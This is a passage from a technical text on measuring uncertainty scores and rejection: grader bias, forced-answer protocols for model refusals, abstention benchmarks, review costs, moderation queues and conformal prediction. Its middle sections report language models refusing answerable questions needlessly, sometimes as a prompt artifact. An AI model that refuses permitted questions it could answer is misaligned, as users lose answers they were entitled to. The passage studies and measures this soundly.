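Grading mistakes are more harmful when they depend on something that also affects the uncertainty score. Santilli and colleagues studied one such factor, answer length, which affects many uncertainty scores and many automatic graders.

ROUGE-L, a common grading metric, matches words that appear in the same order in the answer and the reference. Its F1 version combines the share of the reference's words that match with the share of the answer's words that match. Suppose the reference is "Paris". The answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words aren't in the reference. Several studies count an answer as right only if it scores at least 0.5, so they would mark this correct sentence wrong. An uncertainty score based on the product of token probabilities also tends to rank the longer answer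 as more uncertain, so it would be credited with detecting an error that doesn't exist.

Here is how this creates lift from nothing. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the errors have no connection with length. The grader marks 20% of the right answers in the longer half as wrong and makes no other mistakes. A worthless score ranks the answers by length, and the user rejects the longest 200:

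| | True | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors among the 200 rejected | 20 | 56 |
| D | 10% | 28% |
| Errors among all 1,000 | 100 | 190 |
| e | 10% | 19% |
| Lift | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The observed D is more than three standard deviations above random rejection, so it would pass a significance test. A larger test set would only make the false result look more certain. If the user rejected the 200 shortest answers instead, the observed lift would be about 0.5, so the same grader can also make a good score look harmful.

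Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real tests with eight kinds of uncertainty score, seven graders, four sets of questions and four models of about 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive when the grader compared words or numerical representations of the text, but came last when the grader was a language model.

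They then had four people mark each of 450 answers from one of the models. Language-model judges agreed most closely with the people, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer. Extra words don't lower this score, but a model can score well by listing several possible answers. The rule that Tomani and colleagues used on TriviaQA, which accepts any answer containing the reference, has the same weakness.

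A language-model judge can also be unreliable. If the same model helps calculate the uncertainty score and marks the answers, it may make the same mistake in both roles. Santilli and colleagues also suggest that writing style could influence both a judge's marks and a model's stated confidence.

An easy check is to include answer length among the tested scores. If it has high lift, either long answers are wrong more often or the grader is biased, and marking some long and short answers by hand will show which. For a final result, people could mark every rejected answer and a random sample of all answers, which gives D and e without the automatic grader. In the 1,000-case example, measuring D would require only 50 hand-marked answers.

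### When the model refuses

A language model can withhold its own answer by writing "I don't know", rather than having someone else reject the answer using a score. Its choice to refuse or answer then works as a score with two values. But refused questions have no answers to mark as right or wrong, so half of the four-cell table is missing.

Factuality benchmarks usually leave it missing. *SimpleQA*, a set of short factual questions with one answer each, sorts replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted. As Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, set out, common summaries use only the share of all questions answered correctly, c, and the refusal rate, r:

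- accuracy on attempted questions: c/(1 − r), which is retained accuracy
- F-score: 2c/(2 − r), the harmonic mean of c and the accuracy on attempted questions

Neither formula contains D. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, get 200 wrong and refuse 200. Every published figure would be the same for both, but the refusals could be very different:

| | Model X | Model Y |
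| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 75% | 75% |
| F-score | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Refused questions it would have got wrong | 160 | 40 |
| D | 80% | 20% |
| Base error rate | 36% | 24% |
| Lift | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Model X refuses mostly when it would be wrong, while Model Y would have done slightly better by refusing at random. A model's refusals beat random refusals only if it would have been wrong more often on the questions it refused than on those it attempted, which here means more than 25% of the time.

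Pan and colleagues first let the model answer or refuse each question. They then ask the refused questions again, with new instructions that require an answer, and grade the answers. This forced-answer protocol fills in the missing cells of the four-cell table, and D is the share of forced answers that are wrong.

They use the completed table to calculate a different measure, the Refusal Index, which estimates the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. Because only yes-or-no outcomes are visible, the calculation assumes that they come from two correlated bell curves. The index is meant to stay the same when someone tells the model to be more cautious. When they gave five models four different sets of instructions, the index varied less than the usual summaries, although it still changed noticeably for the smallest model.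 It was less successful at ranking models consistently across eight test settings, with an agreement of 0.47 on a scale where random rankings score 0.25 and identical ones score 1.

D, by contrast, should change with the refusal rate. On one set of questions about Wikipedia articles, five models had an average index of 0.48. For a model with that index and a base error rate of 50%, the bell-curve assumption implies a D of about 78% when the model refuses 20% of questions and 67% when it refuses 50%. D describes the refusals that users see, and the index describes the whole curve if the assumption holds.

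### Is the forced answer a fair stand-in?

A forced answer shows what the user would have received if the model hadn't been allowed to refuse, which is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to allow refusals. But the answer may be a guess, and the instruction to answer may change how the model approaches the question.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, provide a useful test. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems from two collections, FLD and FOLIO. Every problem was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time. When they asked those questions again without it, the models got 66.1% right, so D was 34%. Here are the overall result and two individual ones, with base error rates from a separate run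 that never offered "Unknown":

| | r | D | e | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All models and problems | 34.5% | 34% | 21% | 1.6 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on FOLIO | 15.4% | 36% | 12% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano on FLD | 69.4% | 48% | 38% | 1.2 |

Ling and colleagues emphasise that the models did better than coin tosses on the questions they had refused. They conclude that many refusals are a habit triggered by the extra option. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect, which supports this conclusion. But the values of D show that the models were wrong on the refused questions 1.6 times as often as on all questions. Refusals can be better than random and still be unnecessary two times out of three.

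Lucky guesses complicate this count. With two options, a model that knows nothing still gets half its forced answers right, so D can't be expected to exceed 50%. If each forced answer is either known or a fair guess between k options, the share of refused questions that the model didn't know is:

D × k/(k − 1)

For these logic problems, that is twice 34%, or 68%. Ling and colleagues calculate the complement, estimating that the models knew the answers to about 32% of the questions they refused. With four options the correction is smaller, and with open questions it makes almost no difference. D shouldn't include the correction, since a lucky answer is still right, but the corrected figure is better for judging whether the model had a good reason to refuse.

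Lift also depends on how evaluators measure the base error rate. The 21% in the table comes from asking every question without the "Unknown" option. A two-pass test would instead combine the answers that models gave while "Unknown" was available with forced answers to the questions they refused. The reported averages then give a base error rate of about 18%, which raises lift from 1.6 to 1.9. Pan and colleagues force answers only to the refused questions, so their base error rate mixes two sets of instructions. It would be safer to ask every question under both sets of instructions and report both base error rates.

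Refusals also depend on the wording of the conversation. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved evidence. When the evidence was neutral, adding a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered one model's refusal rate by 31.9 points. An insistent user raised another model's refusal rate by 41.3 points. Some of that rise may have come from the request to confirm a claim, since "I can't confirm that" counted as a refusal. A value of D for refusals therefore applies to a model under particular instructions and may not hold for the same model in another product.

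Evaluators can make the forced answer fairer by changing only the part of the prompt that permits refusal. They can also ask each refused question several times and average the error rate, so that one lucky or unlucky guess has less effect.

### Refusing questions that have no answer

Some benchmarks instead judge a refusal by whether the model should refuse the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly. These questions have no known answer, leave out essential facts, rest on a false assumption, ask for a subjective opinion or concern events after the model's training. The datasets also include answerable questions. Abstention precision is the share of a model's refusals that fall on questions it should refuse, and abstention recall is the share of questions it should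 refuse that it does refuse.

Abstention precision differs from D because its labels are assigned to the questions rather than to the model's answers. If a model refuses an ordinary history question that it would have answered incorrectly, the refusal counts as a detected error in D but as a needless refusal in abstention precision.

The results from Ling and colleagues show how far the measures can differ. They also tested problems whose correct label was "Unknown", and the models chose that option 85.1% of the time, compared with 34.5% on the true-or-false problems. If a test contained equal numbers of both kinds of problem, the same refusals would give:

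- abstention precision: 85.1/(85.1 + 34.5), or 71%
- D on the answerable problems: 34%
- D on all problems, counting any forced answer to an unanswerable one as wrong: 81%

The 81% is misleading because it rises with every unanswerable question in the test. The bird photographs given to a classifier of dog breeds cause the same problem.

Evaluators also disagree about what counts as a refusal. Kirichenko and colleagues count replies that express uncertainty, add caveats or answer only part of the question. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) counts a hedged guess such as "Most likely red" as an answer. The broader definition gives a higher r for the same replies. Some of its "refusals" also contain an answer, which the evaluator can mark without asking the model again. The judge in *AbstentionBench*, a small Llama model, agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so some replies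 will be in the wrong column of the four-cell table under any definition.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) separates the two kinds of failure more cleanly by asking the same multiple-choice question twice. Both versions include an option to abstain, but only one includes the right answer. The test counts abstaining as unnecessary when the right answer is present, and counts choosing an answer as a failure to abstain when the right one is absent. It covered eight models and 194 questions. Calculating D would take a third version, with the right answer present and no option to abstain.

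*MedAbstain* already has such a version. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, built it from two collections of medical exam questions, each in four forms, with or without an option to abstain and with or without key facts. When a question is complete and has no option to abstain, the model's answer is forced. D is the share of wrong forced answers among the questions on which the model abstained when it had the option.

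The benchmark's summary measures (accuracy, abstention rate and prediction set size) aren't enough to calculate D. If a model abstains on 10% of questions and gets 20% wrong when it can't abstain, D could be anything from zero to 100%, depending on how much the two groups of questions overlap. Calculating D requires matching the two sets of results question by question.

The size of the prediction set is another uncertainty score, with a larger set meaning more uncertainty. Each set contains the options that are plausible given the model's probabilities, with a cutoff chosen so that at least 90% of sets should include the right answer. An earlier version of the work, *Do Large Language Models Know When Not to Answer in Medical QA?* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2025), found that sets were larger on average for wrong answers. The gap was wider with LAC, a method that compares each option's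 probability with a single cutoff, so the paper suggests using LAC to find likely mistakes for human review. But set size has only a few possible values, so many answers tie. The later study also found that offering an option to abstain made the sets larger, though some of that increase may be automatic because there is one more option to include.

### What to publish

For an uncertainty score, it is enough to provide a file with one row per question, listing the score, the returned answer and whether that answer was right. Anyone can then calculate D at any rejection rate.

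For refusals, a benchmark or model report would have to add the results of forced answers to the usual three counts. The smallest useful set is:

- the numbers of right and wrong answers to attempted questions
- the numbers of right and wrong forced answers to refused questions
- the instructions for both passes, and how many times the evaluator asked each refused question
- the rule for deciding whether a hedged reply is a refusal
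- the grader's two error rates, measured on answers that people have marked
- separate results for questions that have no right answer

Forcing answers is the only addition that takes much extra work, and it usually takes less than running the benchmark again, since only the refused questions need a second pass. If a model refuses 200 of 1,000 questions, forcing one answer to each adds 200 replies to generate and mark.

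## When is it worth rejecting the cases a score flags?

Rejecting a flagged prediction means that a person has to review the case or the user has to go without an answer, even when the prediction was wrong. Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how that burden compares with the harm from an error.

### The price of a rejection

Suppose an undetected error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, whether or not the model's prediction was wrong. Suppose also that reviewers always find the right answer. Rejecting a fraction r of cases leaves silent failures in e − rD of all cases and adds a rejection cost of rc:

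cost per case = e − rD + rc = e − r(D − c)

Rejecting a set of cases therefore beats rejecting nothing when D exceeds c. Here is the 1,000-case example with c = 0.25:

| Cases rejected | D | Error rate among newly rejected cases | Silent failures | Cost of rejections | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | 94 | 2.5 | 96.5 |
| 50 | 50% | 47.5% | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 |
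| 200 | 30% | 23.3% | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 500 | 17% | 8.3% | 15 | 125 | 140 |

After 200 rejections, D is still 30%, above c, so rejecting all 200 is better than rejecting none. But the last 150 rejections cost 37.5 and caught only 35 errors, so stopping at 50 would have been better. Rejecting more cases lowers the total cost only while the local error rate exceeds c. A user who looked only at D would continue to about 260 rejections, where D falls to 25% and the total cost is back to 100.

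This test is separate from the comparison with random rejection. If c were 0.05, even random rejection would be worthwhile, because 10% of all predictions are wrong. If c were 0.7, none of the sets in the table would be worth rejecting, even though the first has a lift of 6.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule applies the same reasoning to one case at a time. A prediction is worth rejecting when its probability of being wrong exceeds c, so the cut-off on the top-class probability is 1 − c. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives a general form that also applies when some errors are worse than others. In that form, a prediction is worth rejecting when the expected loss from accepting it exceeds the loss from rejecting it.

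They also prove that two other goals lead to the same kind of rule, differing only in the threshold. One user might want to keep as many predictions as possible without exceeding a target error rate, and another might want the lowest error rate while keeping at least a given share of predictions. Both should reject the cases whose expected loss is above their threshold, choosing randomly among ties at the threshold if necessary.

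A fixed review budget therefore implies a range for c, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a missed error. In the example, stopping at 50 rejections makes sense if c is between about 0.23 and 0.48. If a missed error costs 100 times as much as a review, c is 0.01 and the budget is far too small.

If a model is overconfident, rejecting only the cases with a stated probability below 1 − c would reject too few. The user can avoid this by grouping labelled cases into bands by score, measuring the error rate in each band, and setting the threshold where that rate falls to c.

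### When reviewers make mistakes

If reviewers are wrong on a fraction h of the rejected cases, referring m cases replaces mD model errors with mh reviewer errors, so it reduces errors only when D exceeds h. In the example with h = 10%, the final decisions contain 80 errors after 50 referrals, 60 after 200 and 65 after 500. The last 300 referrals would not be worthwhile even if reviews were free, because they replace 25 model errors with 30 reviewer errors.

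With both costs included, a review is worthwhile when the probability of error exceeds h + c. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the threshold as h + c/L when an error costs L. Suppose a review costs $1 and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time. If an error in a payment amount costs $50, the amount needs review when its chance of being wrong exceeds 4%. If an error in a description costs $2, the threshold is 52%, so a single confidence threshold for the whole document would not suit both fields.

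The relevant h is the reviewers' error rate on the flagged cases, which may be higher than their usual rate because a blurred scan or an ambiguous sentence can confuse both a model and a person. *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making* (Popat and Ive, 2023) provides some evidence. Its model looked for depression in hospital discharge notes that several expert teams had labelled, with disagreement on about 10% of cases. Popat and Ive took the majority label as the truth and used the minority label to simulate a reviewer, who was therefore right about 90% of the time, about as often as the model.

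Referring the most uncertain cases improved the model's results on the cases it kept, but the combined results of model and reviewer stayed about the same. If accuracy also stayed about the same, D was about equal to h. D was above the model's average error rate, so the simulated reviewer must also have been wrong more often on flagged cases than on average.

Popat and Ive then ranked cases by the model's uncertainty minus the experts' disagreement, which improved the combined F1 score by 5.5% at referral rates up to 20%. This figure is optimistic because the ranking used the actual disagreements, which also determined where the simulated reviewer was wrong. They had only 73 examples of disagreement, too few to train a model to predict it reliably. The experiment also used no live reviewers, so it is weak evidence about how much harder flagged cases are for doctors.

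A machine can also review the flagged cases. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve 1,308 school maths problems, then solve them five more times and take a majority vote. The vote corrected 120 of roughly 229 wrong answers but changed 28 right ones to wrong. Voting on every problem raised accuracy by 7 points. Voting on only the 10% of answers their score ranked least reliable raised it by about 2.9 points, compared with 0.7 for a random 10%.

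### A moderation test in detail

Online platforms receive far more comments than moderators can read, so they have to choose which ones to review. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied this choice using measures that correspond closely to the ones here:

- "Review efficiency" is D, the share of reviewed comments that the model would have classified wrongly.
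- "Review effectiveness" is the error capture rate.
- "Oracle-model collaborative accuracy" is the accuracy of the final decisions when moderators correct every error they see. It equals 1 − e + rD.

(One passage describes precision and recall the wrong way round, but the formulas are right.) The combined accuracy rises even if the score is worthless, because moderators correct some errors in any random sample. In the 1,000-case example, it would be 92.5% after 50 reviews chosen by score and 90.5% after 50 random reviews, so only 2 points of the gain are due to the score.

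The researchers trained versions of BERT to identify toxic comments in Wikipedia discussions. They tested these models on other Wikipedia comments, about 10% of them toxic, and on comments from around 50 news sites, where only about 2.5% were toxic. The models included ordinary BERT and versions that used dropout, ensembles or SNGP, which makes a network more sensitive to how far an input is from its training data. The share of comments sent for review ranged from 0.1% to 20%.

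The main comparison was between two ways to order the queue. If p is the predicted probability that a comment is toxic, the common approach puts the comments with the highest p first, and the alternative puts the most uncertain first, measured by p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Ordering by uncertainty raised D by more than 30 percentage points in the best cases. It also consistently gave a better combined AUROC, which here measures how well the system separates toxic from other comments after the moderators' corrections. On Wikipedia, changing the order of the queue helped more than changing the model.

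However, ranking by toxicity had the higher D at higher review rates, starting at about 2% on news comments. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest this was because the models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so a long queue of comments the models rated toxic eventually contained many errors. Ranking by uncertainty still gave the better combined AUROC, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off between toxic and harmless.

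Kivlichan and colleagues also tried focal loss, a training method that concentrates on difficult examples. On Wikipedia, it raised ordinary BERT's accuracy from 92.3% to 94.8% but lowered AUPR-E from 0.405 to 0.380. The drop in AUPR-E probably reflects the lower base error rate rather than a worse ranking, because failure AUROC rose from 0.923 to 0.941. They instead describe the result as a trade-off between better predictions and worse uncertainty.

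The biggest simplification is assuming that the moderator is always right. People disagree about what counts as toxic, and comments with p near 0.5 probably include many of those disputed cases, so the gains in combined accuracy are upper limits.

### What moderation studies imply about c

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of reviewing a language model's moderation decision from the reviewer's time, and the cost of an error from lost customers, which gave a c of about 0.64. They then trained a small model to predict the language model's errors from its probabilities, its stated confidence and its reports of missing evidence or unclear policy.

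D follows from their F1 scores and numbers of reviews. On a test set of roughly 900 text decisions, 150 of them wrong, these are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| | Reviews | Errors caught | D | Total cost, in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No review | 0 | 0 | – | 150 |
| Top-class probability | 339 | 119 | 35% | 248 |
| Trained score | 148 | 105 | 71% | 140 |

Top-class probability found errors at about twice the random rate, yet using it cost far more than never reviewing anything. The trained score saved about 7%. Bachar and colleagues report a much larger saving, from $127 without review to $38. However, their formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts the cost of each caught one, so it counts the benefit of a catch twice.

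D for the trained score exceeded 64% for only two of the seven language models tested on this dataset, and D for top-class probability exceeded it for none. This is partly because the same formula set the thresholds. Counting each catch twice makes a review seem worthwhile at an error probability of only 32%, so a stricter threshold might have saved money on more of the models.

The answer also depends on whose costs count. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, surveyed 160 people about decisions by a fictional social network on 40 tweets. Participants on the main scale could give any number to show how strongly they agreed or disagreed, and the researchers rescaled the answers to run from −100 to 100:

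| Decision | Average value |
| --- | --- |
| Correctly leaves a harmless post alone | 36.3 |
| Correctly identifies hate speech | 18.2 |
| Passes the post to a moderator | −4.8 |
| Wrongly flags a harmless post | −16.7 |
| Misses hate speech | −28.1 |

By these figures, participants considered missed hate speech worse than a wrongly flagged post, although the paper's discussion says the opposite.

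Since a correct automatic decision has positive value here, sending it to a moderator loses that value and causes a delay. Rejecting a prediction is therefore worthwhile only if its probability of error exceeds about 64% for "harmless" and 66% for "hateful". With accurate probabilities and only two categories, the error probability is never above 50%, so the user should accept everything. Lammerts and colleagues found that the best policy was to reject nothing in five of six tests of three classifiers, and to reject 4% of predictions in the sixth.

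They then gave correct decisions a value of zero, reasoning that users expect them. This lowered the thresholds to 17% and 29%. On posts similar to the training data, the best policy for one classifier, DistilBERT, rejected 20% of predictions, and the reported accuracies imply a D of about 42%. On posts from another source, where DistilBERT's base error rate was 36%, the best policy rejected 99.6%. Almost any review was worthwhile there because the base error rate was above both thresholds. The survey measured only users' reactions, so these thresholds leave out moderators' wages and the harm of reading hateful posts.

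### Spending a fixed budget

When the number of reviews is fixed, a score that catches more errors may not lead to more corrections. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test with 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half deliberately wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking the answers by estimated risk of error gave a D of about 99%. Multiplying that risk by how easy the error would be to fix and how serious it was gave a D of 100%.

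The two are practically equal by D, but the first queue contained about 43 errors that the available evidence could correct, and the second contained about 102. A wrong number is easy to replace if the right one is in a table, but an overstated conclusion may have no single correction. The second queue also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. Park and colleagues assigned seriousness and ease of repair by type of error, and no people reviewed the answers, so the size of the advantage may differ with real reviewers. Their repair measure also doesn't count bad answers that a reviewer might withdraw without being able to correct them.

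### The errors that nobody reviews

D says nothing directly about silent failures. In the 1,000-case example, D is 50% after 50 rejections, but 75 of the 100 errors remain.

Gulati and Wunder's results show how extreme this can be. They trained a score on the internal activations of a language model as it judged its own answers, then used it to choose 5% of answers for review. The problems in MATH are harder than those in GSM8K:

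| Model and test | e | D | Error capture | Error rate among unreviewed answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 59% | 49% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 81% | 23% | 14.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 93% | 25% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | about 100% | 10% | 46.7% |

The bottom row has a nearly perfect D and by far the most silent failures. No score could have done better there, because almost half the answers were wrong and the budget covered only one in twenty. The top row has the lowest D, but its users would see far fewer wrong answers.

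Reviewing more answers does little to catch errors that the score ranks as safe. In a test on financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) measured how many of the model's high-confidence errors each score caught when 20% of all answers were reviewed. Random review would catch about 20% of these errors. Scores based on the model's output caught 7–25%, and scores based on internal activations caught 26–40%.

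The simplest way to measure silent failures is to check a random sample of the accepted predictions. In the 1,000-case example with 50 rejections, 7.9% of accepted predictions are wrong. If a team using the same model on many more cases checked 300 accepted predictions and found 24 errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the error rate would run from 5.4% to 11.6%. The sample has to be random because checking only the most uncertain accepted predictions would overestimate the error rate.

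### Limits on errors among accepted predictions

Some methods aim to control the error rate among accepted predictions directly. Conformal prediction does this with prediction sets. The user chooses ε, the share of sets that may miss the right label. For each possible label, the method measures how strange the case would look if that label were right, for example by its distance from the nearest known case with that label. It includes the label if more than a fraction ε of known cases look at least as strange.

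With two categories, a set can contain neither label, one label or both. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, accept a prediction only when its set contains exactly one. An empty set always misses the right label and a set with both labels never does, so every other miss must be an accepted error:

error rate among accepted predictions = (ε − share of empty sets)/(share of single-label sets)

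Suppose ε is 5%, and 1,000 new cases produce 10 empty sets, 600 with one label and 390 with both. About 50 sets should miss the right label. Ten of those are the empty ones, which leaves about 40 errors among the 600 accepted predictions, or 6.7%. The error rate among accepted predictions can therefore exceed the 5% limit, which applies to all sets. The estimate doesn't require the right answers for the new cases, so it is useful for tracking silent failures, but it doesn't provide D.

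The calculation depends on several conditions:

- The known and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. A new camera or a change in the mix of patients can break this condition, just as it can undermine a fixed threshold.
- The formula is exact only if the method breaks ties at random and learns the right label after each prediction. Most systems instead use one fixed set of labelled cases for calibration. An unlucky set can then make the true error rate higher than intended, so the guarantee has to allow for a small chance of failure.
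- The error rate is an average over all accepted cases. It can be much higher within one group, although a version called Mondrian conformal prediction can control the rate at which sets miss the right label separately for each category.

The user also may not be able to choose the rejection rate freely. In a test on chemical data with a simple nearest-neighbour method, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that at most about 40% of sets contained exactly one label, whatever the value of ε. A user of that system would have to reject at least about 60% of cases, even if each review cost more than the error it might prevent.
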